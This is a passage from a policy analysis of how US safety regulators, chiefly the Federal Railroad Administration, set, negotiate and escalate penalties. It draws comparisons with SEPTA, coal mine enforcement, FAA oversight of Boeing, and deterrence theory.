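The simulations also depend on how strongly plants respond to penalties, and newer evidence suggests the response may be weak. In *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same $3,000 minimum after 2008, when the state began to clear a backlog of more than 12,000 unpunished violations. They compared public treatment plants in California with a weighted combination of plants in 33 other states. Penalties had no detectable effect on ammonia, solids or oxygen-depleting waste, and the apparent drop in pathogens could have been due to chance. Late reports from private facilities fell sharply, probably because sending a form on time is easy. Kang and Silveira had no comparison with other states, so they may have attributed some improvement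 to penalties that had other causes.

A fixed penalty can be a poor match for the cost of compliance. A minimum of $3,000 is plenty for a late form but very little for a plant that needs rebuilding. The state fined Paso Robles six times between 2004 and 2016, for a total of nearly $1 million, while the city's violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100. They fell sharply only after the city upgraded its plant. Pismo Beach had far fewer violations after a $14 million overhaul in 2006, but its penalties over the previous five years had totaled only about $375,000.

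The second row of the table may be the most useful for railroads. Before 2006, California's regulators charged more per violation when a plant had many violations in the same quarter. According to the model, a flat amount per violation would have required 10 percent more in fines to get the same compliance. FRA's listed amounts are flat, so ten ordinary violations of a rule cost ten times as much as one unless the lawyers go above the list. FRA could publish a higher amount for repeated violations of the same rule, which would keep some of the benefit of judgment while leaving the lawyers less to decide. It would have to adjust for the size of the railroad, because Union Pacific will have more violations than a short line.

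## How penalties are negotiated down

Companies paid $21.1 million in fiscal 2025 to close cases in which FRA had first demanded $30.6 million. About a fifth of the difference came from charges that FRA gave up because it could not prove them or had set the amount too high. The rest was a discount on penalties that FRA thought it could win.

### The settlement conference

A large railroad usually settles hundreds of cases together. In fiscal 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) closed 960 cases with Union Pacific, 585 with BNSF and 517 with Norfolk Southern. The counts are high partly because FRA has treated each violation report as a separate case since it moved to a paperless system in 2020. A full 40-hour week of negotiation would have allowed two and a half minutes for each Union Pacific case.

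If FRA's lawyers accept a legal defense, they terminate the charge and the railroad pays nothing. If the violation stands but FRA set the penalty wrongly, the lawyers correct the amount, which FRA calls a partial termination. The provable amount is what remains after these changes.

The railroad can also offer mitigation, meaning reasons it deserves a lower penalty even though FRA could win. Typical examples are improving training, recordkeeping or job briefings, or disciplining the managers or workers responsible. The repair that FRA requires before any settlement is not supposed to count for much by itself. The two sides then exchange offers until they agree.

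In each of three Amtrak cases under the railroad operating rules, FRA first demanded $19,600, corrected that to $9,500, and accepted $6,100. Amtrak paid less than a third of the original demand, but about three quarters of the reduction came from the correction. Before March 2023, FRA's schedules listed $9,500 for some violations that now cost $19,600, so the demand letters may have used the wrong year's amounts.

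Hazardous materials cases follow a slightly different route. FRA sends a notice of probable violation and normally ends the case with an order based on a finding that the company knowingly broke the rule. The company can still negotiate the penalty amount before FRA issues the order.

### Why both sides settle

A contested case costs both sides money, and that usually leaves room for a deal. Suppose FRA demands a penalty *F*. FRA thinks it has a chance *p* of winning and would spend *c* on the case. The railroad thinks FRA's chance is *q* and would spend *d*. Then:

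- the least FRA should accept is *pF* − *c*
- the most the railroad should pay is *qF* + *d*, or *F* if that is lower, since it can always end the case by paying the demand

Both sides do better by settling for any sum between these two than by contesting the case. The table uses invented numbers. FRA puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, while the railroad puts FRA's chance at 50 percent. A contested case would cost FRA $2,000 and the railroad $3,000.

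| Demand | Least FRA should accept | Most the railroad should pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| $100,000 | $88,000 | $53,000 | No deal |

Small cases settle easily, even when the two sides disagree badly about who would win, because fighting costs a lot relative to the penalty. In a $100,000 case, the same disagreement puts their estimates of the expected penalty $40,000 apart, far more than the $5,000 they would save by settling, so they should go to a hearing. The Federal Railroad Administration's cases are mostly small, and it referred none to the Attorney General in fiscal 2025.

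The example leaves out repeated dealings and mitigation. FRA and BNSF will negotiate again next year, so FRA may refuse a low offer that would make sense in a single case, because accepting it would invite more low offers. A railroad that has retrained its crews can also argue that *F* itself should be smaller. The numbers in the example can be chosen to produce almost any discount. These were chosen to give midpoints of 75 percent because many real settlements came out there, so the match is not evidence for the model.

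Under the model, if FRA's new hearing procedure costs it less than lawsuits, settlements should gradually rise as a share of the provable amount once companies take the procedure seriously. FRA could not yet use the procedure for the fiscal 2025 settlements. In the $10,000 case, cutting FRA's cost from $2,000 to $1,200 would raise the least it should accept to $7,800 and the midpoint to $7,900. If settlements don't rise, either hearings are no cheaper than lawsuits or something other than cost was setting the discount.

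### What companies paid in fiscal 2025

For the cases that the Federal Railroad Administration closed during the year, the totals were:

- initial assessment: $30.57 million
- terminated: $1.90 million
- provable amount: $28.67 million
- settlement: $21.11 million

Companies paid 69 percent of the initial assessment and 74 percent of the provable amount. Both percentages are calculated from the totals because not all of FRA's "difference" figures are reliable. FRA listed the difference between the initial assessment and the settlement as $9,448,844, but subtracting the settlement from the initial assessment gives $9,459,144.

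| Company or group | Initial assessment | Share terminated | Settlement as share of initial assessment | Settlement as share of provable amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | $4.34 million | 1% | 74% | 75% |
| Norfolk Southern | $4.34 million | 1% | 73% | 74% |
| Canadian National | $0.70 million | 0% | 72% | 73% |
| CSX | $3.46 million | 1% | 72% | 73% |
| Union Pacific | $7.75 million | 4% | 70% | 73% |
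| Canadian Pacific Kansas City | $0.72 million | 12% | 68% | 78% |
| Amtrak | $0.26 million | 26% | 55% | 75% |
| Class II railroads | $0.82 million | 1% | 68% | 68% |
| Class III railroads | $3.81 million | 11% | 60% | 67% |
| Hazardous materials shippers | $3.74 million | 15% | 67% | 80% |

Amtrak seems to have done much better than the six large freight railroads, but only because FRA terminated more of its charges. On the remaining charges, it paid about the same share as BNSF. Amtrak also had only 27 cases, and five of them (the three described above and two radio cases) account for most of the terminated amount.

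Canadian Pacific Kansas City is a similar case. FRA dropped one freight car case worth $30,900 and three of the four counts in a locomotive case worth $41,200. The railroad then paid the remaining $10,300 in full. It also paid the reduced demand in full in two other cases, which helps explain why it paid the highest share of the provable amount among the large railroads. Perhaps it gave up a further discount in return for the cuts. If so, legal corrections and bargains are less distinct than FRA's two columns suggest.

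On 18 September 2025, FRA closed 29 Union Pacific cases numbered from 2020 to 2022 without any penalty. They were worth about $194,000 in total, more than half the value of everything FRA terminated for the railroad that year. FRA marked each one only as "Case Terminated". The evidence may have been weak from the start, or it may have become harder to use as the cases aged. Either way, Union Pacific would have had good reason to leave weak cases open.

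Shippers of hazardous materials had many charges terminated, then paid a high share of the penalties on the rest. A plausible reason is that FRA has to show that a shipper acted knowingly, which gives shippers a defense that railroads usually lack. Once that defense has failed, a shipper may have fewer grounds for seeking a lower penalty.

FRA's policy is typically to halve penalties for small companies, but the reduction is hard to see in its demand letters. In closed cases, its initial demands averaged about $6,600 per violation for Class III railroads and $6,700 for the seven largest railroads. The Class III railroads ended up paying about $3,900 per violation, roughly a fifth less than the $4,800 the largest paid. Settlement therefore accounts for only part of the expected reduction. The remaining gap may reflect differences in the rules the two groups break, or FRA may not apply the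 policy as often as it suggests.

### The same discount in case after case

Almost nine in ten of BNSF's cases settled at exactly 75 percent of the initial assessment. The most common reduction was from $5,000 to $3,750, as in BNSF 2024-038(SA). The Federal Railroad Administration listed 39 settlements in a row at 75 percent between case numbers 136 and 175 of the 2024 series. They covered brakes and safety appliances, freight cars, locomotives, track, signals, radio communications and hazardous materials, with initial assessments from $2,100 to $10,000. It seems unlikely that 39 different faults under seven sets of rules each earned the same reduction on their merits.

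The discount also applied to the most serious penalties. In a freight car case, Union Pacific paid $26,637, exactly 75 percent of the $35,516 FRA had demanded, which was then the legal maximum for an ordinary violation.

All of BNSF's cases closed on 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year, and FRA's cases with each of the other large railroads also generally closed on a single day in September. FRA reports its penalties by fiscal year and publicizes the total. A railroad that knows FRA wants to count its penalties in this year's total has some leverage in the last week of September. But an annual conference would also produce this pattern of closing dates, and the talks may have ended before the settlements were dated.

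The pattern predates the current process. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Fiscal Year 2019 Enforcement Report*, most BNSF cases closed on 30 September 2019 for 73 percent of the amount demanded, so a $2,500 demand became $1,825. Most Amtrak cases closed a week earlier at 76 percent. When FRA demanded $1,000 from BNSF, 73 percent would have been $730, but BNSF paid $853. It paid $1,706 for two such violations and $2,559 for three. These are multiples of $853, evidently the legal minimum that applied. The two sides seem to have used a fixed percentage except where the law required more.

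Canadian National's settlements varied more. FRA closed all 104 of the railroad's cases on 9 September 2025, but the railroad paid between 63 and 78 percent of the provable amount. Even in brake and safety appliance cases with the same $5,000 demand, it paid between $3,450 and $3,700. This variation is closer to what the bargaining model predicts. In the $5,000 example, the midpoint is $3,875 if both sides put FRA's chance of winning at 95 percent, and $2,750 if both put it at 50 percent. Overall, Canadian National still paid 73 percent of the provable amount, within two points of BNSF.

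### A standing discount or a reward

FRA describes its discounts as a response to mitigation. The 2019 report quotes an independent consultant who argued in 2009 that the power to compromise keeps enforcement proportionate to each violation. That is a good argument for discounts that vary with the facts, but a uniform discount can't match penalties to violations, because taking a quarter off every penalty leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

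There are three plausible explanations for the 75 percent:

- **A standing discount.** FRA takes a quarter off for any large railroad that settles. The real penalty for the badly placed car is then $14,700, and a railroad can plan on that.
- **A package price.** The two sides argue about the total, taking account of everything the railroad has done, and then spread the result evenly over the cases. The bargaining may be serious even though the figure for each case is only bookkeeping.
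- **A reward with a fixed rate.** FRA gives a quarter off whenever the railroad does some particular thing, such as retraining the workers involved, and BNSF nearly always does it.

The exceptions count somewhat against a pure standing discount, because they show that someone looked at these cases individually. BNSF paid in full in 13 of 16 hours-of-service cases where FRA had demanded $4,200, though elsewhere railroads got large reductions on such charges. Norfolk Southern paid about 65 percent in most of its accident-reporting cases and 75 percent in most equipment cases. In one BNSF track case with five violations, FRA thought it could prove violations carrying $51,500 in penalties and accepted $10,500. That is $2,100 per violation, a common amount for minor track violations, so the lawyers may have agreed that the faults were less serious than the inspector thought.

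In ordinary cases, a package price or a standing discount seems the most likely explanation. FRA requires repairs before every settlement, so repairs cannot explain why one railroad deserves a discount and another doesn't. The similar overall rates also suggest that settlements follow custom. The seven largest railroads (eight in 2019, before a merger) paid 73.7 percent of the provable amount in fiscal 2019 and 73.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Their efforts to prevent repeat violations were probably not worth almost exactly the same in both years.

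FRA could settle the question by recording, for each discount, what the railroad did beyond the required repair, when it did so, what evidence it supplied and how much credit it received. If railroads that did nothing extra still got 25 percent off, the discount would be a standing one. A package settlement would need only one entry, listing the railroad's commitments and the cases they covered. FRA could also run an experiment in which it tells a railroad that a random half of its cases qualify for credit only with evidence of further improvement, and then sees whether the railroad supplies any.

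### The streamlined process

In January 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2026) announced a new settlement process that it had introduced for the seven largest railroads during fiscal 2025. Conferences now concentrate on the most significant cases. For problems such as defective wheels, a railroad may get a reduction if it makes the repair and discusses it with the employees who maintain its cars and locomotives, to stop the fault from recurring. FRA argued that the process brings quicker corrections, better practices and less long litigation, and that the prospect of a lower penalty encourages railroads to share information.

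The case for spending less time on routine faults is strong. Nobody can usefully discuss 960 cases in a few days, and an hour on why several crews left cars in the wrong place is probably more useful than haggling over forty worn brake parts. A standard discount also treats railroads alike. Requiring a conversation with the mechanical employees adds something to the repair, and it is fairly easy to check because an inspector can ask the employees whether it happened.

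FRA offered one result as evidence, a record $15.4 million in penalties from the large railroads, but the new process probably had little to do with it. In fiscal 2019, large railroads closed 3,854 violations for $9.2 million, and in fiscal 2025 they closed 3,207 for $15.5 million. They paid almost the same share of the provable amount in both years, but FRA's average initial demand rose from about $3,400 to $6,700 per violation, which almost exactly matches the doubling of the penalty schedules in 2023. Progressive Railroading's *FRA collected increased rail safety fines in 2025* (2026) likewise attributed the 25 percent rise in all rail safety fines over the previous year largely to the updated schedules.

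FRA has advertised a different measure in the past. METRO Magazine's *Added enforcement leads to FRA’s highest-ever penalty collection rate* (2016) reported FRA's announcement that it would collect 75 percent of the penalties it issued to railroads in fiscal 2015, the highest share ever. The corresponding share in fiscal 2025 was about 70 percent, although FRA may have calculated the earlier figure slightly differently.

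The new process may still be a good one. Its benefits would show up as faster repairs, fewer repeat defects and more time for serious cases, but the announcement includes no figures on any of these. It also omits the size of the reduction and what a railroad must produce to prove that the discussion took place. If the reduction is 25 percent and railroads need no proof, the process is mostly the old discount with a better explanation.

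### What a negotiator can decide in advance

The legal minimum is a weak floor because it is so low. Norfolk Southern paid $1,052 in each of two cases where FRA had demanded $5,000 and thought it could prove the full amount. An agency could set a higher floor as a share of the provable amount, such as 60 percent, and let its lawyers go lower only with a senior colleague's written approval. This would add little work because, leaving aside terminated cases, only three of BNSF's 585 settled below 60 percent.

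If regulators publish a penalty floor, companies will treat it as the expected penalty and bargain toward it. Keeping the floor confidential would help, at least until companies could infer it from a few years of settlements. A floor also tempts the regulator's lawyers to drop charges they would otherwise have discounted heavily, so managers should track dropped charges and discounts together.

Lawyers at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) could record a short reason for each reduction, such as "weak evidence", "retrained staff" or "inability to pay". FRA cited limited resources when it declined to publish a report on each dismissal, but at five minutes each, reasons for all 3,909 closed cases would take about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one lawyer's time. Package settlements would reduce that considerably. The larger drawback is probably that a written reason can embarrass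 the person who gave it, though that is also why it is useful.

**Credit only for verified improvements.** Railroads must already make repairs in order to settle, so a discount for the repair alone rewards them for something they had to do anyway. FRA could instead split the discount. A railroad might get 10 percent off for settling, which saves both sides the expense of a fight, and up to 15 percent more for improvements that FRA has checked. A railroad that earned the full discount would pay the same 75 percent as now.

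A work order or a photograph is easy to check, but it is also easy to produce for the one car in question. A visit is better evidence but takes an inspector's day, and on a $5,000 case the extra 15 percent is worth only $750. That is too little to change how a railroad trains people or to justify a visit. But BNSF's discount on the provable amount came to about $1.09 million for the year. FRA could offer most of that for one or two large improvements, such as a new inspection routine in every yard where the same brake fault keeps turning up, and send inspectors to a sample of the yards before agreeing to the lower figure.

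## Promised repairs, and tougher measures when they fail

A regulator can lower a penalty in exchange for promises from the company, such as to retrain staff, change its inspection routine, spend a set sum on safety equipment or let an outsider check its work. A compliance agreement puts these promises in writing, with dates. The promises can be worth far more than the fine, but it is harder to check whether a company has kept them than whether it has paid.

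### How a regulator checks a promise

For single faults, FRA relies heavily on the railroad's own account of the repair. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an inspector who recommends a penalty can also require the railroad to report how it fixed the problem. The report is due 30 days after the end of the month in which the railroad was notified, so a railroad notified on 1 March has until 30 April. The railroad picks the one code that best describes its remedy, such as replacing a part or lowering train speeds, and adds a short description only if it chooses "other". Willfully falsifying a report is a crime.

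A repair report works for a broken handhold, because an inspector can look at the car later. But FRA requires no report for a past lapse that nobody can undo, such as a crew that worked too many hours, even though a promise of better training or scheduling matters most in those cases.

FRA can use a consent order for bigger promises. It serves a notice of investigation with a proposed order attached, and the company can agree to an order instead of contesting the allegations. The company then gives up its right to challenge the order in court. If it later breaks the order, FRA can fine it for that alone, without arguing again about what the company should have done.

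Another method is to make part of the penalty payable only if the company fails to improve as promised. In December 2015, Boeing agreed to pay the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, $12 million and to improve its quality controls and internal oversight. It would owe up to $24 million more over the next five years if it fell short. In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of this because Boeing had missed some of its targets. The method worked in that the FAA measured Boeing's progress and penalized the shortfall, but the additional penalty was less than a quarter of the sum at risk and tiny for a company of Boeing's size.

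An outside monitor costs the regulator little because the company usually pays. But this can compromise the monitor's independence, particularly if the company also chooses the monitor. The Justice Department's 2024 plea deal with Boeing, over a fraud charge arising from the 737 MAX, would have given the company an independent monitor for three years. A judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the department agreed instead to a compliance consultant hired by Boeing.

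### Persuasion first, with something tougher in reserve

The best-known advice on what to do when a company breaks a promise comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *The Benign Big Gun* (1992), a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator should start with persuasion, move to a harsher measure if the company exploits its patience, and return to persuasion once the company complies. Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) presents the measures as a pyramid, with the least intrusive at the wide base and the most intrusive at the top. Most companies comply after some talk at the base because they know the harshest measures exist.

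Part of the argument, from the political scientist John Scholz, assumes the company acts only on calculated self-interest. Scholz modeled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a trusting partner, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In a common version, the company scores 3 points a year while both sides cooperate, 5 in a year when it cheats a trusting regulator, and 1 in a year when neither cooperates. Suppose the regulator plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying whatever the company did the year before. Over ten years, a company that always complies scores 30, while one that always cheats scores 14 (5 in the first year and 1 in each of the other nine).

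With the same numbers, the idea fails in three cases. If the two sides meet only once, the company scores 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If the company knows which year will be the last, it can comply for nine years, cheat in the tenth and score 32, so a plant about to close needs closer watching. The idea also fails if the regulator reacts too slowly. Each extra year of undetected or unpunished cheating is worth 4 points, so the cheater breaks even with the honest company if the regulator takes five years to respond, and does better if it takes longer.

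The rest of the argument assumes that companies don't decide only by weighing costs and benefits. Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspections in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes. He found that many managers did costly things simply because the law required them, even where they faced almost no risk of punishment, and that they resented inspectors who assumed the worst. Starting with punishment would waste that goodwill. It would also use up the regulator's resources, since a very punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines."

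Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. The exact figures are unreliable because they were an administrator's impression, but the estimate explains why a measure that the regulator almost never uses can still matter.

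One objection is that some owners are too stubborn to respond to fines. A few nursing home proprietors reportedly let the state close their facilities rather than take instructions. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this and conclude that the regulator also needs measures that stop the activity, such as revoking a license. They also concede that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking firm the regulator will meet only once, but answer that punishing everyone in such cases costs too much except for serious offenses.

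A harder case is a company that wants to comply but has no money. Ayres and Braithwaite think the regulator must punish it to defend the standard. That seems wrong if the punishment is a fine, which takes money the company needs for repairs. Limiting what the company may operate is usually better, since it removes the danger while the company looks for funds.

Escalating one step at a time can also be too slow when the danger is catastrophic, as Baldwin and Black (2008) pointed out in *Really responsive regulation*. The usual reply is that starting with persuasion is only a presumption, and a regulator can go straight to the toughest measures in an emergency. This reply holds if the regulator recognizes the emergency in time.

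Finally, inspectors may misjudge whom they are dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite describe companies where everything depends on which manager is on duty. An inspector who escalates on the basis of attitude may be too lenient with a charming manager whose track is in bad condition and too harsh with a rude one whose track is in good condition. It is safer to tie escalation to events anyone can check, such as a repeated defect or a missed deadline, as FRA's track manual partly does.

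### The fires in Philadelphia

FRA's most severe tool is the emergency order, which can restrict or prohibit an operation immediately. FRA can issue one without showing that the railroad broke any rule, and the railroad gets a hearing only afterward. FRA issued one on 1 October 2025 against SEPTA, the Philadelphia region's public transit agency. FRA's reasons appear in the Federal Register's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025).

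SEPTA had about 225 Silverliner IV electric rail cars, built in the mid-1970s. In February 2025 one caught fire, and about 325 passengers climbed down onto the trackside. Another gave off smoke in June. A third burned in July, injuring a crew member and a firefighter. FRA and accident investigators met SEPTA on 8 August, and FRA asked for a plan. Two weeks later SEPTA sent a plan that promised, among other things, to take cars out of service at the first warning signs.

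FRA thought the plan identified many of the right problems. Then, on 23 September, the car that had smoked in June overheated again, apparently because someone had fitted the wrong replacement part. Two days later a motor caught fire on another car. A warning light had been on since the previous day, but several train crews failed to report it and the mechanics who inspected the car overnight did not fix the fault. FRA concluded that it could no longer rely on SEPTA's assurances and cooperation alone, and it issued the order within a week.

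The order let the trains keep running but set 14 conditions, most of them much easier to check than the August promises. SEPTA had to inspect every car on a schedule that FRA approved, audit its own repairs at random every day on more than one shift, and require engineers to report sluggish braking or acceleration within five minutes. It also had to equip every car with circuits that cut the power if equipment overheated. FRA reserved the option to fine SEPTA or bar individuals from safety work.

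SEPTA soon asked for more time on two conditions. According to the Federal Register's *Emergency Order to Prevent Fire Hazards on Passenger Equipment Operated by SEPTA* (2025), FRA allowed until 14 November for the inspections, as SEPTA had asked, but only until 5 December for the circuits, ten days less than it wanted. In exchange, FRA required SEPTA to brief every train crew and mechanic, keep attendance records that FRA could see, and update its plan weekly as the inspections turned up new causes. This is a good way to grant an extension because it also gives the regulator more information.

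SEPTA finished the inspections on 14 November. By early January it had repaired 180 of 223 cars and was about to restore its morning express trains, according to CBS News' *SEPTA to resume all Regional Rail morning express service Monday*. It missed the deadline for the circuits, which it blamed on a shortage of the special wire, and was still installing them when it last updated *Responding to the Federal Railroad Administration Emergency Order* in January.

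The order could not solve the underlying problem, SEPTA's lack of money. These cars make up about two-thirds of its regional fleet, and the agency said it could not afford to replace them. A large fine would have left it with even less money. According to CBS News' *SEPTA to receive $13.3 million in federal funding to modernize Regional Rail*, the agency has won a $13.3 million federal grant toward new cars, less than 1 percent of the replacement project's $2 billion cost.

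### The measures FRA did not use

The rest of FRA's tougher measures saw little use in fiscal 2025, as the Federal Railroad Administration's figures show:

| Measure | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Special notices for repairs | No count in the annual report |
| Warning letters to individuals from FRA's lawyers | 0 |
| Civil penalties against individuals | 0 |
| Notices proposing to bar or suspend an individual | 6 |
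| Compliance orders | 0 |
| Formal agreements short of an order | 0 |
| Cases referred to the Attorney General | 0 |
| Emergency orders | 1 |

Strictly speaking, even the last figure should be zero, because FRA issued the SEPTA order the day after the fiscal year ended. FRA included it because most of the investigation had taken place during the year.

On a favorable reading, the pyramid is working. Railroads fixed their faults and settled, so FRA had no reason to go further, and the SEPTA order showed that FRA would act when persuasion failed. The six notices also suggest that FRA is willing to pursue individuals and would rather remove an unfit person than fine one.

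On an unfavorable reading, FRA had stopped using these measures and railroads knew it. A company that broke the same rule year after year would then expect only another discounted fine. The SEPTA case fits this reading too. In FRA's published account, the agency went straight from a meeting and a voluntary plan to an emergency order, and two cars had already burned out by the time it asked for the plan.

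Procedure may explain the gap in the middle. FRA can impose a compliance order only after a notice, 30 days for a reply and an opportunity for a hearing, and the process can take up to a year. A fine is easier and an emergency order is faster, so a sensible official might never choose the compliance order. FRA would then have only mild and drastic measures, although the theory depends on having steps between them.

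The zeros don't answer the question, because an agency would report the same numbers whether it never needed its strongest measures or never dared to use them. It would help to know how often inspectors found a fault again after the railroad had reported fixing it, and what they did next. If they usually issued a special notice, which slows trains or takes equipment out of service, it would be much more plausible that FRA didn't need its strongest measures. FRA could publish figures on both.

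### Coal mines and the cost of delay

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had a strong measure that it failed to use in time. Under a 1977 law, it can declare that a mine has a pattern of serious violations. Miners must then leave the area affected by each new serious violation until the company fixes it. This rule applies until an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations.

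However, MSHA's own rules counted only final violations, meaning those the company had accepted or had appealed without success. After a series of mine disasters in 2006, Congress and MSHA raised penalties sharply, and companies began contesting far more violations. By early 2010 the commission that hears these appeals had a backlog of about 16,000 cases, several times as many as in 2006. A company could keep its violations from counting for years by contesting all of them, so the higher fines had made it harder for MSHA to use its toughest measures.

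On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In December 2007 MSHA had warned the mine that it might declare a pattern of violations there. The mine reduced its serious violations and avoided the declaration, but the violations then rose again. In 2009 inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine, including 48 orders that required miners to leave part of it. Appeals did not prevent inspectors from issuing these 48 orders, but each one ended when the company fixed the particular problem.

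Contested violations were one reason that MSHA failed to escalate. Another was a programming error that left some of the mine's final violations out of a 2009 screening. The agency later said that the mine would otherwise have been flagged for further review. In September 2010, the Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA had never successfully used its pattern power in 32 years. A panel convened by the government's mine safety researchers concluded in 2012 that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. Nobody can know whether a pattern declaration alone would have prevented it.

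MSHA declared its first patterns of violations in April 2011. In 2013 it began counting violations when inspectors issued them, whether or not the company had appealed. Mining companies objected that they could face tougher enforcement for violations that a judge might later dismiss. That is a real drawback, but under the old rule a company could delay the count by appealing.

FRA is better placed here, because its emergency orders and special notices take effect before any appeal. Its compliance orders are again the weak point, because they have to wait for a hearing if the railroad wants one. The hearings that FRA introduced for ordinary penalties in 2026 could also create a backlog if the large railroads requested hundreds of them. If FRA ever adopts a fixed rule for escalating after repeated violations, it should decide beforehand whether contested violations count.

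### Aviation after 2015

In June 2015 the FAA adopted its Compliance Philosophy. Inspectors who found an unintentional violation, such as one caused by a simple mistake or a flawed procedure, would normally work with the company or pilot to correct it and seek no penalty. The FAA kept fines and license actions for reckless or deliberate conduct and for people who would not or could not correct the problem. It argued mainly that airlines and pilots who do not fear punishment will report more errors, which lets the agency find dangers before an accident. The policy is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's advice, provided inspectors escalate when a correction fails.

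GAO reviewed the policy in 2020 and found that the FAA had never evaluated whether it was working and that no office was responsible for overseeing it across the agency. After five years, neither the FAA nor its critics could show whether cooperation had improved compliance or made things worse. Accident counts don't help much, because serious airline accidents were already rare before the change.

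Reviews of two airlines found problems with the FAA's follow-up. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that FAA inspectors had not consistently documented the risks behind 36 in-flight engine shutdowns at Allegiant Air since 2011. Some of this happened before the new policy, so the policy cannot fully explain it. In February 2020 the same office found that Southwest Airlines had carried about 17 million passengers on used aircraft without confirming that the planes met American standards. The FAA had known about the problem and let Southwest keep flying the planes while it checked the records.

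The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators, including a House of Representatives committee, mostly criticized how the FAA certified the aircraft and how much of that work it had delegated to Boeing employees. Their findings are poor evidence about the 2015 policy, which concerns violations found in service and in production, and bear more on whether a regulator can depend on a company's own people to check its promises.

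In January 2024, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA barred Boeing from raising production above 38 a month and demanded a plan to fix its quality problems. In October 2024, the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. In October 2025, the FAA checked Boeing's production lines and let the company move to 42 a month. Each additional aircraft a month is worth tens of millions of dollars to Boeing, so the cap gave it a much stronger reason to satisfy inspectors than the $5.4 million it had paid for missing its earlier targets.

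## Whether reduced penalties still deter violations

Economists would analyze Boeing's choices by comparing what a company saves by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a fine as one more cost of doing business. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies it to regulated companies. A company that cares only about money breaks a rule when:

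money saved > chance of a fine × fine paid

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. In fiscal 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration demanded penalties for 4,977 violations, a little under 2 percent of the defects its inspectors recorded. The table uses a rate of 2 percent, an assumed demand of $6,000 per violation, which is close to the real average, and an assumed settlement 30 percent below the demand.

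| Policy | Share of recorded defects fined | Fine paid | Expected penalty per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 2% | $4,200 | $84 |
| No discount | 2% | $6,000 | $120 |
| Fines for twice as many defects | 4% | $4,200 | $168 |
| Fines for every defect | 100% | $4,200 | $4,200 |

Removing the discount would raise the expected penalty by 43 percent, as would fining 2.9 percent of defects instead of 2 percent. The discount matters less than the share of defects fined because FRA can never collect more than its full demand, but with enough lawyers it could fine many times as many defects as it does now.

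The real totals also vary much more with the number of fines than with the discount. Settlements in fiscal 2025 came to about $105 per recorded defect for Union Pacific, $76 for BNSF and $44 for Canadian National, although all three railroads paid between 70 and 74 percent of what FRA first demanded. These figures are rough because many of the settlements concern defects from earlier years.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) doubled its penalty schedules in 2023 and collects a larger share of its demands than it did in 2009, yet the average defect costs railroads no more in real terms. According to FRA's *Fiscal Year 2009 Enforcement Report* (2009), companies that year paid 64 percent of the initial demand and about $2,100 per violation, roughly half the 2025 average. But inspectors recommended penalties for 3.5 percent of defects in 2009, compared with 2.5 percent in 2025. Settlements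 came to about $55 per defect in 2009, or roughly $80 in 2025 prices, compared with $78 in 2025.

All these figures assume that an inspector has already found the defect. A consultants' study that FRA printed with its 2009 report estimated that inspectors can check about 0.2 percent of the industry's cars, locomotives, track and so on. Applying that share directly would cut the $84 to 17 cents. The true figure must be higher, because a fault can last for months and inspectors go where they expect trouble. Still, a railroad that weighed only repair costs against fines would leave most faults alone.

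Union Pacific paid $5.4 million in FRA penalties in fiscal 2025. The company had revenue of $24.5 billion and operating income of $9.8 billion in calendar 2025, according to Trains' *Union Pacific reports record financial results*. The penalties equaled about two hours of revenue, and paying everything FRA first demanded would have added another 50 minutes.

Fines on this scale are too small to threaten the company's finances, but they can still deter violations. A railroad of any size that is certain to pay a $4,200 fine saves money by making a $500 repair instead. If the chance of paying is 2 percent, the expected fine is $84, so only repairs that cost up to that amount are worthwhile.

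The fine should also increase as a violation gets worse. Heyes points out that once a company has decided to break a rule, how badly it breaks it depends on the extra penalty for going further. A flat fine for a missed repair gives a railroad no reason to make the repair on the second day rather than the sixtieth. FRA could solve this in principle by charging each day as a separate violation. But the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 averaged only 1.3 violations each, so it probably seldom charges for more than a day or two.

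### Why companies comply anyway

Railroads comply much more often than this arithmetic predicts. In fiscal 2025 inspectors examined 2.7 million units, such as cars, locomotives and miles of track, and recorded about 269,000 defects. So at least nine in ten units had no recorded defect, even though inspectors focus on places where they expect problems.

The economist Winston Harrington described the same puzzle in pollution control in 1988. Regulators rarely punished the violations they knew about and the fines were small, yet companies complied most of the time. In Connecticut, one of his examples, which Heyes repeats, the state knew of 800 violations in an average year and imposed 21 penalties, averaging $221. It fined 2.6 percent of known violations, a rate close to FRA's, so the expected penalty was less than $6 per known violation.

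Part of the puzzle may come from poor measurement, because regulators tend to list a company as compliant until they prove it isn't. In 1979 the General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully complying with air pollution limits actually were. Another early study found that 65 percent of industrial sources broke the limits at some point, but only 11 percent of the time.

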